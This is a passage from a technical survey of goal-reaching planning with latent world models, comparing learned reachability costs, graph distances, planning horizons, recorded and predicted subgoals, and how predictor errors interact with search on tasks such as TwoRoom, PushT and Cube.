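The less accurate estimate can produce better plans because the wall blocks the direct path to the goal. Suppose the agent stands at the wall, with the goal 10 units away on the other side and the door 40 units along the wall. The route is 40 units to the door, 10 through it and 40 back, 90 in total. If the agent moves 20 units towards the door, the straight-line distance rises from 10 to about 22, but the remaining route falls from 90 to 70. A planning objective based on reachability therefore rewards this move, while one based on proximity penalizes it.

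Singh checked this by comparing pairs of positions with the same straight-line separation. For pairs 60 to 80 units apart, the head estimated 45 steps when both positions were in the same room and 56 when they were on opposite sides of the wall. Averaged over all separations, the head's estimate was 24% higher for pairs across the wall, the squared latent distance was 4% lower, and the distance between decoded positions was the same.

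These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per checkpoint and 50 problems per comparison. The effect on distant TwoRoom goals is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence of how much a temporal cost helps when a robot has to handle objects. Li and colleagues tested their head on one such task, Cube, where it raised success from 6.7% to at most 11.0%. On Reacher, it raised success from 88.7% to at most 94.0%.

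### Which pairs the head needs to see

If a developer samples pairs of frames without controlling the time between them, most pairs will be close together, and a head trained on them learns little about distant goals. On the distance-controlled test, Li and colleagues' head solved 97.5% of problems when the training gaps ranged up to the length of a whole recording, but 36.7% when it was trained on the same number of pairs with no gap over 50 steps.

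The recordings must also cover the passages that connect one region to another. Li and colleagues tested this by training heads on true path lengths for one of their models. Without any states near the door, the head solved none of 100 problems. With half of the states near the door, it solved all of them. When the labels were time gaps instead, adding frames near the door raised success from 7% to 60%. Most of that gain was on goals in the same room, and success across the wall rose only from 12% to 26%, so this comparison doesn't show that the head learned to route through the door.

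A head trained on path lengths in one layout may fail in another. When Li and colleagues moved the door, their head solved 70% of problems with the door in one new position and 44% with it in another. When they rotated the wall by 90 degrees, it solved none.

Yu and Ye avoid predicting an exact number of steps. They train a small network $f$ on three frames from one recording, an anchor $z_t$, a near frame $z_{t+k}$ and a far frame $z_{t+k+\Delta}$, with the loss

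$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big),$$

where $d$ is a scaled straight-line distance between outputs of $f$ and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the far frame is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the near one. Since a search mostly needs to know which of two outcomes is better, an ordering may be enough.

On four tasks, this cost function raised average success with a gradient-based planner from 32.7% to 63.0%. The gains were 41 percentage points on a maze with a four-legged robot, 38 on a four-room version of TwoRoom, 31 on Cube and 11 on PushT. The Cube test also shortened the starting horizon from four predictor steps to two, so the cost function does not account for all of that gain.

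Success depends on which predicted states the cost scores. The 63.0% comes from scoring only the last one or two. When Yu and Ye averaged the learned distance over every predicted step, success on Cube fell to 4%, compared with 32% for the ordinary cost. Their explanation is that the arm has to approach and grasp the cube first, and these states still look far from the goal, so averaging penalizes plans that pass through them. In the four-room task, where the agent can make steady progress, averaging did slightly better than scoring the end.

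### Measuring along the training data

The method of You et al. needs no trained head. It encodes a random sample of training frames and connects two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each connection is as long as the distance between its two latents. To score a candidate, the program attaches the candidate's predicted final latent and the goal latent to this graph and finds the shortest path between them. This is like measuring along the coiled rope. The agent is never inside the wall, so chains of similar images should lead through the door, though a very thin wall might allow a false connection.

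The table compares the graph cost with the usual distance for one LeWorldModel model per task. Near goals are 25 steps away, and distant goals are 75 steps away on TwoRoom and 100 on the other tasks.

| Task | Near, latent distance | Near, graph | Distant, latent distance | Distant, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4% | 99.8% | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 99.6% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 100.0% |
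| Cube | 47.6% | 57.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| PushT | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.8% | 27.9% |

One search takes at most 7% longer with the graph, since the program computes the paths between training latents in advance.

The graph cost nearly solves TwoRoom and Reacher but leaves many failures on Cube and PushT, which involve contact. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube and a gripper holding it produce similar images, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder maps these two states to nearby points, the path length between them will not reflect this difference. The graph is also undirected, so it assigns the same length to a change and its reverse, even though one may be easy and the other impossible. The heads used by Singh and by Li and colleagues have the same limitation, because they learn one time gap for both orders of the frames.

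### Shortest paths from poor recordings

Time gaps are good distance labels only if the recorded paths are reasonably direct. In the TwoRoom recordings, the time gap and the true path length had a rank correlation of 0.88. But a robot that moves at random may take 60 steps to get somewhere it could have reached in five, and a head trained on that gap would overestimate the distance.

Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, had already dealt with this problem for pixel-predicting planners. Their method, MBOLD, was a precursor of the recent temporal costs and learned entirely from random robot motion. It uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of the best possible behaviour even from poor data. The training rule moves $Q(s_t,a_t,g)$ towards 1 if the next image is the goal $g$, and otherwise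 towards

$$\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', g),$$

with a discount $\gamma$ below one. The maximum lets the method join a good stretch of one recording to a good stretch of another. In the ideal case $Q = \gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps still needed after the action, so $d = \log_\gamma Q$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.59 corresponds to five steps.

MBOLD also needed training examples of distant goals. If every training goal is a state that the robot reached later in the same recording, the network is never trained on unreachable goals and underestimates the distance to them. Random images from other recordings could serve as distant goals, but the network could tell most of them apart by the arm alone. Tian and colleagues therefore chose images in which the arm had nearly the same joint angles but the objects were probably elsewhere. This counters the arm's dominance in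 the cost without masking the arm out of the image.

MBOLD improved success by at least 50% in relative terms over earlier ways of scoring predicted images. This held for every task, including closing a drawer with a real robot.

### Training the latent to reflect reaching cost

Instead of adding a cost to a finished model, a developer can train the encoder so that the ordinary distance already measures the effort of reaching the goal. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, charge one unit for every step the agent is not at the goal, discount later steps by $\gamma$, and train the encoder so that

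$$\lVert E(s) - E(g)\rVert \approx 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}$$

for a goal $d$ steps away. Like MBOLD, they use a form of Q-learning, so the recordings need not take the shortest route.

Compared with ordinary training, success rose from 55% to 63% and from 89% to 94% on two versions of the Wall task, but fell from 54% to 49% on a maze. A quasi-distance, which may give different values for A to B and B to A, raised success on all three, to 71%, 96% and 63%. It helped even on Wall, where the true cost is the same in both directions, and Destrade and colleagues attribute this to the function's greater flexibility. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training lowered success to 61%, 85% and 43%. Their best models therefore train the encoder on reaching cost alone and fit the predictor afterwards.

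This distance also flattens far from the goal, for a different reason. One extra step at distance $d$ adds $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the 11th step adds 0.82, but the 101st adds only 0.13, which a small error in the network can hide.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats reachability as a yes-or-no question. Its method, RC-aux, trains a head $R(z, z', h)$ to estimate whether the agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. If one frame comes 30 steps after another, the pair is a positive example for a budget of 40 steps and a negative one for a budget of 20, so the head cannot succeed just by recognizing that both frames come from the same recording. Training the head also updates the encoder, which changes the latent. During planning, the head can reduce the ordinary cost of plans that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable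 in the remaining steps.

Compared with a LeWorldModel given the same amount of extra training, RC-aux raised success from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall and from 88.8% to 98.0% on TwoRoom. Gains on Reacher and Cube were three to four points, smaller than the spread between groups of test problems, and PushT did not improve. Reachability accounts for only part of the gain on Wall, because RC-aux also trains the predictor on its own multi-step forecasts. With the ordinary planning cost, success on Wall was 69.6% with multi-step training alone, 60.0% with reachability training alone, and 74.8% with both. It rose to 83.6% when the planner also used the learned reachability estimates.

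A learned cost on a frozen model is easier to try first, since it takes little computation and leaves the predictor unchanged. Retraining the model makes more sense if a probe shows that the latent lacks the necessary information, because no cost computed from a frozen latent can restore it.

### Learning the cost outward from the goal

Most of these methods learn from existing recordings. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) let the planner collect its own. The planner first tries problems that begin near the goal, using raw latent distance as the cost because it often works at that range. In successful attempts, later frames should generally have a lower cost than earlier ones, so pairs of frames from these attempts can train a small adapter that transforms both latents before they are compared. The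 planner then uses the improved cost to try starts farther away, and the process repeats.

The encoder was a frozen I-JEPA model, pretrained on images. On 50 problems with new goals, success rose from 54% to 98% on DotWall, which resembles TwoRoom, and from 82% to 96% on a U-shaped PointMaze. All 27 DotWall problems solved with the raw distance were still solved.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and door without retraining the adapter. The cost put 85.8% of position pairs in the right order with the adapter, compared with 71.9% with raw distance. They measured only this ordering and ran no plans on the new layouts, so the result is not directly comparable with the drop in success that Li and colleagues saw after moving the door.

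The method needs a signal for when an attempt has succeeded and a way to place the agent at chosen starting points. DotWall took 6,121 attempts even though its state has only two coordinates. Covering the possible positions of an arm and several objects would take far more.

### Where raw distance still serves

You and colleagues found that latent distance ordered positions well within 12 pixels of the goal on TwoRoom, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation over a whole map was −0.17. Their graph cost therefore uses the straight-line distance whenever the two latents lie in each other's neighbourhood. In PointMaze, planning with either raw distance or the adapted cost solved all 25 problems that needed no detour.

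PushT shows that replacing a useful local signal can do harm. Li and colleagues trained a head there on differences in the physical state instead of time. For goals 25 steps away, raw distance solved 88% of problems and the head 78%. They then combined the two costs after putting them on the same scale:

$$c_{\text{mix}} = \frac{c_{\text{lat}}-\mu_{\text{lat}}}{\sigma_{\text{lat}}} + \lambda\,\frac{m-\mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

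where each mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from the current set of candidates. With $\lambda = 1$, the mixture solved 86% of near problems, 52.7% instead of 40.0% at 50 steps, and 22.0% instead of 16.0% at 75 steps.

The ranking of candidates improved much more than success did. At 75 steps, the rank correlation with the real outcome rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but few candidates reached the goal, so even with a perfect ranking there would often have been no good candidate to rank first.

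Raw distance is therefore a reasonable default for goals that the agent can approach directly within one plan. For longer routes or detours, it is worth first plotting this distance against the number of steps to the goal, which requires only recorded frames and no planning.

### A learned cost can be wrong too

A temporal head normally trains on latents of real frames, but the planner applies it to predicted ones. Singh measured how this affects the head's error on held-out pairs. For the main checkpoint, the average error was 12.5 steps when both latents were real and 12.9 when one was predicted, an increase of 3%. With the released LeWorldModel weights, whose predictor is less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps, or 74%.

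The remedy is to include predicted latents in training. The developer runs the predictor on the recorded actions, pairs its output with a real later frame, and uses the known time gap as the label. RC-aux also trains its head on such pairs. For the released weights, this reduced the increase in error from 74% to 11%.

Even after this training, the learned head was not the best choice. The planner solved 34% of distant goals with the head and 70% with the distance between linearly decoded positions, compared with 14% for raw latent distance. Singh attributes this to a linear map degrading more gently than a neural network when a latent drifts away from the training data. Li and colleagues' heads reached 96.7% after training on real latents only, so training on predicted latents is not always necessary, and the error comparison shows when it is. If the error remains large after retraining,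 a simpler distance measure is safer.

Li and colleagues also tested new heads on seven other checkpoints with goals 25 steps away. The heads did better than raw distance on four checkpoints and the same on two, though none of these differences was statistically clear. On the seventh, successes fell from 45 to 30 out of 50. That checkpoint came from the third pass through the training data, much earlier than the others, so a poor predictor may have caused the drop, but they did not test this.

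With a learned cost, the search may choose a bad plan because errors in the cost lower its score, just as the predictor's errors can. Sommer and Schilling's results suggest this may happen. They trained a critic, a network that estimates the number of steps to the goal, and used it with several planners. For TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, CEM with this critic solved 73.0% of problems on LeWorldModel and 49.3% on PLDM. Their own planner, a network trained to improve plans, solved 99.3% and 94.0% with the same critics and world models. It ran the predictor on only nine plans per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. If CEM's failed plans had lower critic scores than the other planner's plans, CEM was exploiting errors. If they had higher scores, it searched badly. The success rates don't show which happened, but logging the final scores would.

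The graph cost provides some protection against plans that stray from the training data, because its path includes the distance from the predicted latent to the nearest training latents. To test whether this penalty explains the graph cost's success, You et al. kept it but replaced the path through the graph with a straight line between the same training latents. On distant TwoRoom goals, this version succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for raw distance and 94.6% for the full graph cost. On Cube and PushT, the penalty alone did not help. Most of the gain therefore comes from measuring the distance better, and only a small part from keeping the search near the data.

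## Setting the planning horizon and intermediate targets

A learned reachability cost changes how the planner ranks outcomes. Two other remedies keep the ordinary distance to the goal as the cost. The planner can look further ahead, or it can aim at an intermediate target closer than the final goal. Both address the gap between how far the planner looks and how far away the goal is, since many planners look about five predictor steps ahead and the goal may be fifty steps away.

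### How a planner gets stuck

Suppose an agent stands 7 units to the left of a wall, with its goal 7 units to the right of the wall, directly opposite. The only door is 24 units up the wall. At one unit per step, the agent needs 25 steps to reach the door and another 25 to reach the goal. The planner looks five steps ahead and scores each plan by the straight-line distance from its endpoint to the goal.

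This distance is 14 at the start. Five steps straight at the wall lower it to 9, while five steps towards the door lower it only to 13.5, so the planner chooses the wall. At the wall, the distance is 7. Five steps along the wall towards the door would raise it to 8.6, so the plan with the lowest distance is now to stay put, and replanning from a new frame gives the same result. Going through the door beats standing still only if the planner looks more than 42 steps ahead, because the agent needs 24 steps to reach the door and another 18 to bring the distance back down to 7.

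Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that such a planner can freeze even without a wall. In their construction, predictions are exact and the search always finds the best plan. (Wrong predictions can also make an agent stall, but that is a separate problem.) The states lie on the curve $c(s) = (s, s^2)$ and the goal is at $s = 2$. Each action increases $s$ by anything from 0 to 1/8, and the planner chooses five actions at a time. Its score is the squared distance to the goal:

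$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2 .$$

The agent only has to keep moving forward. If it starts at $s = -1.5$ and takes the largest useful steps, the score changes as follows.

| Blocks of five actions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position $s$ | −1.5 | −0.875 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.625 | 2 |
| Squared distance to the goal | 15.3 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

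From the starting position, every forward movement within one block raises the score, which the planner minimizes, so the best plan is five actions of size zero. The planner chooses it again at every later decision. The same happens from any start between −1.5 and −1. If the actions can also go backwards, the agent moves back to about −1.71 and stops.

The planner solves the problem in six blocks when given the positions in the table as successive targets, using the same predictions and search. A longer horizon would also work. From $s = -1.5$, the planner must look at least 17 actions ahead for moving forward to be worthwhile.

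Liu and colleagues designed the curve to produce this failure, so the proof shows that freezing is possible, not that it is common.

### How far ahead the ranking holds

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar measured how distant a target can be before the score no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. They trained predictors on frozen encoders, using recordings from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. In their tests, one control step covers two environment actions.

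At a given moment in an expert demonstration, they took the expert's next five control steps and 100 random alternatives. The model predicted $K$ steps for each sequence $a$ and compared them with the demonstration frame $L$ steps ahead:

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1\le k\le K}\big[\,1-\cos(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\, z_{t+L})\,\big].$$

The score uses the predicted state closest to the target. The plannable range is the largest tested $L$ at which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

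With $K = 5$, the range was five to ten control steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish a task, typically about 33. In recordings of a real robot arm, the range was zero to five recorded steps, although the steps differ in length and this test did not involve controlling the robot.

The scores of different plans differ little when the target lies far beyond the end of the prediction. In one set of situations, where lower scores are better, the best random candidate scored 40% below the average for a target five steps away but only 3% below it for a target 20 steps away. For closing a drawer, the score was misleading at 20 steps, since about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

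Alrasheed and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. A predictor with 305 million parameters instead of 3.75 million forecast better but had the same range of ten steps. Training the predictor on five steps of its own output instead of one extended the range from five to ten, but training on 20 steps did not extend it further. Only looking further ahead extended the range beyond ten. With $K = 20$, the expert's sequence beat all 100 random ones for targets 20 steps away, the largest distance in that comparison.

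The encoder also mattered. The table gives the range for $K = 5$ and the result of a harder test, in which the alternatives were noisy copies of the expert's actions and the prediction extended to the target 20 steps away.

| Frozen encoder | What it learned from | Plannable range | Noisy alternatives that beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predicting video features | 10 steps | 13.0% |
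| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting video features | 5 steps | 20.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 5 steps | 28.9% |
| DINOv2 | Matching views of an image | 10 steps | 33.7% |
| VideoPrism | Matching video with text | 5 steps | 35.4% |

V-JEPA 2.1 did well in both tests. DINOv2 scored best for distant targets in the first test but came fourth in the second. When three of the encoders controlled the arm, DINOv2 did best with distant targets and V-JEPA 2.1 did best with targets five steps away. The ranking of encoders at one target distance may therefore not hold at another.

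### Perfect prediction does not remove the limit

Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator to rule it out as the cause. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It scored plans by the true distance of the hand, gripper opening and objects from a target state further along an expert demonstration. The target moved forward as the arm made progress. The planner solved 92% of episodes across 16 tasks when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was 20 steps ahead, about the same as the learned model (40%).

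The drop cannot come from prediction errors. It also doesn't depend on a faulty encoder, because the score did not use an encoder. But the simulator and the learned model used different scores, so their similar results at 20 steps do not show that the learned model predicted well. On three tasks where the learned planner failed every time, searching ten times as many candidates still solved none of 60 episodes.

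Jia and colleagues found a related change on PushT. At the usual goal distance, most of DINO-WM's failures were search failures. When they doubled the distance, half of the failures were scoring failures, in which a bad plan had a lower predicted cost than a known solution.

### Looking further ahead

Alrasheed and colleagues next compared the remedies over 320 episodes in which the learned model controlled the arm. The goal image showed the completed task in the same episode. In pure imagination, the planner sees only the first frame and plans each later move from its own predictions.

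| Steps predicted | New frame after every step | Target | Relative computation per plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Goal image | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | Yes | Goal image | 1 | 30% |
| 30 | No | Goal image | 6 | 36% |
| 30 | Yes | Goal image | 1 | 47% |
| 30 | Yes | Goal image | 6 | 52% |
| 5 | Yes | Expert frame five steps ahead | 1 | 76% |

Replanning adds little when the horizon is too short to get past the obstacle, as in the wall example, and more with a horizon of 30. The planner that scored 47% used about the same computation as the five-step planners because it tried only 17 candidates per round instead of 100. The gain was smaller when the goal image came from another episode, where the objects could be in other places. In that case, the larger budget raised success from 25% to 32%, but success fell on five of the 16 tasks.

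A longer planning horizon has lowered success on PushT. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel with goals 50 and 75 actions away. For the nearer goals, success fell from 52.7% to 22.0% when the horizon increased from five blocks to ten, with five actions per block. For the farther goals, success was 18.0% with five blocks, 10.7% with ten and 3.3% with 15, although 15 blocks cover all 75 actions.

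CEM still used 300 candidates and 30 rounds, although it now had to find 150 numbers instead of 50. Forecast errors could also grow over more steps. The Meta-World planner tolerated both, perhaps because it only needed to find a good first step before observing the scene again. A developer can check a longer horizon with little effort by repeating the ranking test on recorded demonstrations. In Alrasheed and colleagues' work, that test correctly predicted whether success would be high or low on seven of eight further tasks.

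### Which predicted step to score

A planner often predicts more steps than it executes. Suppose the goal is three blocks away, and the planner plans five blocks ahead but executes only one before replanning. One plan moves three times and then waits twice. Another waits twice and then moves three times. Both end at the goal, so a score based on the final state is the same for both. If the planner picks the second plan, the agent waits for one block and faces the same choice again, so it may never move.

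Prefix scoring, which scores the last step the agent will execute, breaks this tie. After one block, the first plan is two blocks from the goal and the second is still three away. A running cost, which sums the distances at all predicted steps, also favours the first plan, with a total of $2+1+0+0+0 = 3$ against $3+3+2+1+0 = 9$.

In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that prefix scoring fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, and that running costs substantially repaired a broader set of standard tasks. Caselli and colleagues' results show how much the mismatch may matter. With final-state scoring on PushT goals 50 actions away, LeWorldModel solved 52.7% of problems when it executed all five blocks and 36.0% when it replanned after one. But Liu and colleagues found that replanning after each block raised success on distant goals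 in TwoRoom and Reacher and made no difference on PushT, so frequent replanning is not always harmful with final-state scoring.

Neither prefix scoring nor a running cost solves the detour problem. Prefix scoring evaluates a plan even earlier, and a running cost penalizes every step spent away from the goal. For this reason, Yu and Ye's learned distance did badly on Cube when they averaged it over all predicted steps. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best single-number cost that Vesessook and Yang tried reached 26.5%, even with an added estimate of future value. A system that used a local controller to steer through waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

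### Nearby targets from recordings

The expert frames in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests came from a demonstration of the very episode that the planner had to solve. A robot in use would not have one. Liu and colleagues instead take targets from the recordings that trained the world model, excluding the test episodes. Their method, Anchored Planning, needs no further training:

1. Estimate how many actions remain until the goal, with a minimum of five.
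2. Search the recordings for two frames that far apart, the earlier one similar to the current frame and the later one similar to the goal image.
3. Use the frame five actions after the earlier one as the target.
4. Plan five actions towards this target with CEM, execute them, and start again with a smaller number of remaining actions.

The distant frame ensures that the segment leads roughly where the agent needs to go, and the nearby frame is a target the planner can reach. If the recorded segment begins with a detour, the nearby frame leads the agent along it.

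The table shows the success rate, in percent, on 128 problems per task. The two right-hand columns use the same LeWorldModel checkpoint and search over one block of five actions, and differ only in the target. LeWorldModel's own planner searches over 25 actions.

| Task and distance | LeWorldModel's planner | One block, final goal | One block, recorded target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 25 actions | 32.0 | 28.9 | 63.3 |
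| Cube, 150 actions | 15.6 | 7.0 | 46.9 |
| PushT, 25 actions | 60.9 | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| PushT, 140 actions | 7.0 | 2.3 | 69.5 |
| Reacher, 25 actions | 68.8 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| Reacher, 150 actions | 66.4 | 25.8 | 75.8 |
| TwoRoom, 25 actions | 77.3 | 30.5 | 89.1 |
| TwoRoom, 100 actions | 17.2 | 1.6 | 46.9 |

Some figures for near goals are lower than in other studies because Liu and colleagues chose the problems differently. With the usual selection, LeWorldModel's planner solved 71.9% of the Cube problems instead of 32.0%.

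On every task, two rounds of CEM with a recorded target did better than 30 rounds with the final goal. But a longer plan can work better when the route to the goal is direct. On Reacher goals 50 actions away, LeWorldModel's planner solved 95.3%, while planning towards a recorded target solved 81.3%.

Many of the failures looked like the frozen planner in the proof. On distant PushT goals, 100 of the 125 failed runs with the final goal ended with the agent and block almost motionless. All 89 successful runs with recorded targets included a detour, but the definition of a detour is generous. It only requires the physical error to rise by half the success tolerance at some point. On Reacher, none of the 95 failed runs with the final goal stalled.

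Success depended on how far apart the targets were. Averaged over the four tasks, it was 43.0% with a target one action ahead, 69.9% with three, 59.8% with five and 54.1% with ten. A target slightly inside the planner's reach therefore worked best, while one that was too close gave the planner little guidance.

Anchored Planning has two drawbacks that these tests partly hide. It needs the number of actions between the start and the goal, which the evaluation supplied here. Someone who has only a photograph must guess it. In a variant that chose among recorded action blocks instead of searching with CEM, success fell from 83.8% to 9.6% when the search span did not shorten as the agent progressed.

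The method also needs recordings that pass near the desired route. If these recordings include actions, those actions may account for most of the method's success. Copying the actions of the closest match, with no prediction, solved 83.0% of the problems, almost as many as ranking eight recorded blocks with the world model. The model helped more after a small disturbance at the start, when ranking solved 72.3% and copying 65.6%. Vesessook and Yang also found that retrieving the nearest recording remained a strong baseline.

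### Subgoals that the planner predicts

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, train a second predictor that generates intermediate targets, or subgoals. It works in the same latent space as the ordinary predictor but takes much larger steps. Its inputs are macro-actions, short lists of numbers that a network computes from a sequence of recorded actions. On a robot arm, four numbers can represent up to four seconds of movement.

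Planning takes place at two levels. The upper level searches for macro-actions $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ that bring its predicted final latent close to the goal:

$$\min_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n} \lVert z_g - F^{(2)}(\ell_{1:n}; z_0)\rVert_1 .$$

The first latent along this plan, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal. The lower level then searches for ordinary actions that reach it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_h} \lVert \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h}; z_0)\rVert_1 .$$

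The robot executes the first action, takes a new frame, and repeats both searches. A macro-action can contain a complete detour, such as moving to a cup, closing the gripper and lifting. The upper predictor needs fewer steps to reach the goal, so errors grow less. For forecasts of 1.5 seconds or more, one of its large steps was more accurate than many small ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with V-JEPA 2-AC as the lower level. Given a single goal image, the ordinary planner failed to pick up an object and place it elsewhere in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. With predicted subgoals, the robot succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials. Subgoals also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%.

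When the researchers gave the ordinary planner a hand-made image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The lower-level world model was therefore good enough, and the planner had struggled because it was given only a single distant goal. Predicted subgoals gave most of the same improvement without anyone having to photograph the grasp. The remaining failures came mostly from misjudged depth and near misses.

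In simulation, subgoals helped more when the goal was farther away. For PushT goals 25, 50 and 75 actions away, DINO-WM solved 84%, 55% and 17% without subgoals and 89%, 78% and 61% with them. At the two longer distances, the planner without subgoals had a horizon long enough to reach the goal, so horizon length alone was again not enough. Enlarging its model from 44 to 98 million parameters, slightly more than the two-level system has, lowered its success at 50 actions to 35%.

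The two-level planner could match or exceed the ordinary one with as little as a third of the planning time, but it requires training a second predictor beforehand. For PushT, this predictor had 75 million parameters, three times as many as the lower-level one. Caselli and colleagues built a smaller version for LeWorldModel. It took 7.6 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor for PushT and 12.8 hours on a newer H100 for Cube.

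### Unreachable and misleading subgoals

A subgoal can lie on a good route and still be out of the lower planner's reach. If the upper level sets a cup already in the air as the subgoal, the lower level has to find the grasp by itself, so it faces the original problem over a shorter distance. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they varied how many numbers represent each macro-action. With too few, the upper level found no valid plan. With too many, its plans were valid, but the subgoals required complicated movements that the lower level could not find. Four numbers worked best on the Franka arm.

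A misleading subgoal is worse, because the agent may reach it and be no closer to the final goal. Caselli and colleagues found that adding predicted subgoals to LeWorldModel reduced success from 52.7% to 38.7% on PushT goals 50 actions away. When they replaced the predicted subgoals with latents of real later frames from the recording, success rose to 73.3%. This shows that the lower planner could follow good subgoals and that the drop came from the poor ones supplied by the upper level.

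They traced the fault by measuring how far the two successive subgoals were from the corresponding recorded latents. When they computed the macro-actions from the recording, the squared error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. When CEM chose the macro-actions, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. CEM had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through an intermediate state that made no sense. The upper level's score covers only the last state, even though the lower level acts on the first subgoal.

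Their remedy keeps the search near macro-actions computed from real recordings. At 50 actions, this raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%, still below planning without subgoals. At 75 actions, it raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for planning without subgoals. Following the first set of subgoals in order, instead of generating new ones along the way, raised success at 50 actions to 64.0%. At 75 actions it lowered success to 22.0%, presumably because a plan that long contained errors that the upper level could no longer correct.

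These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Caselli and colleagues report the best of eight planner settings for the two-level system but tried only three for ordinary planning at these distances, and the two-level search also scored far more candidates. Their results still help explain why subgoals worked so much better for Zhang and colleagues, who limited the search from the start to the range of macro-actions seen in training. Caselli and colleagues point to the larger DINO-WM model as a reason for the difference.

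A developer whose planner gets worse with subgoals can replace those subgoals with recorded frames. If the planner then succeeds again, the upper level needs a narrower search or subgoals closer together. If it still fails, the lower planner cannot reach even good subgoals at that spacing.

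## Training the predictor for use inside a search

The misleading subgoals on PushT came from a search that moved away from the recorded macro-actions. The same problem arises with ordinary actions because developers train a predictor on recorded actions, but the planner runs it on whatever actions the search generates and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.

### What the recordings leave open

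A recording shows only one action from each state. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, explain how this can leave the effect of an action undetermined. Suppose an agent on a line moves from position $s$ to $s + a$, and the operator who made the recordings always chose $a = -s/2$. Every recorded step then ends at $s/2$. For any number $k$, the predictor

$$P(s,a) = \tfrac{s}{2} + k\left(a + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)$$

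fits these recordings perfectly, because the bracket is always zero. The correct value is $k = 1$. With $k = 0$ the action has no predicted effect, and with $k = -1$ its effect is reversed. If the agent stands at 1 and the goal is at 3, a planner using $k = -1$ selects $a = -3$. The model predicts a landing exactly on the goal, and the agent ends up at −2. The validation error is still zero if the same operator made the validation recordings.

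Real operators vary their actions somewhat. For a locally linear model, Wu and colleagues show that the information about one direction of action grows with the number of samples times the variance of the action in that direction at a fixed state. More recordings from an operator who hardly varies their actions in a given state therefore add little. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a hidden cause influences both the recorded action and the outcome. For example, if an operator pushes harder whenever a block is heavy, the recordings may suggest that pushing harder does not move blocks further.

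A predictor that is accurate for almost every action can still fail, because the search picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose the predictor scores 9,000 plans, and its predicted cost is off by 1 for 8,999 of them. The remaining plan has a real cost of 200 but a predicted cost of 0. The average error is only about 1.02, but the search picks that plan if no other plan has a predicted cost as low.

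Wu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\hat a$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost in a set of candidates $\mathcal C$, and let $c$ here be the real squared distance from the goal. Under simplifying assumptions,

$$c(\hat a) - \min_{a \in \mathcal C} c(a) \;\le\; 4R\Big[(1+L^H)\,\varepsilon_{\text{enc}} + \max_{a\in\mathcal C}\varepsilon(a)\Big].$$

The prediction error for plan $a$ is $\varepsilon(a)$. The upper limits are $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ on the encoding error at the start and the goal, $L$ on how much the predictor can magnify a difference between latents in one step, and $R$ on the distance from the goal. The bound depends on the largest prediction error among the candidate plans, so a low average error on recorded actions does not guarantee anything about the selected plan. However, a large error is harmless if it only makes a bad plan look worse.

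### Better-looking predictions and worse control

Reinforcement learning researchers noticed the problem before latent planners became common. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, credit Lambert and colleagues with naming it "objective mismatch" in 2020.

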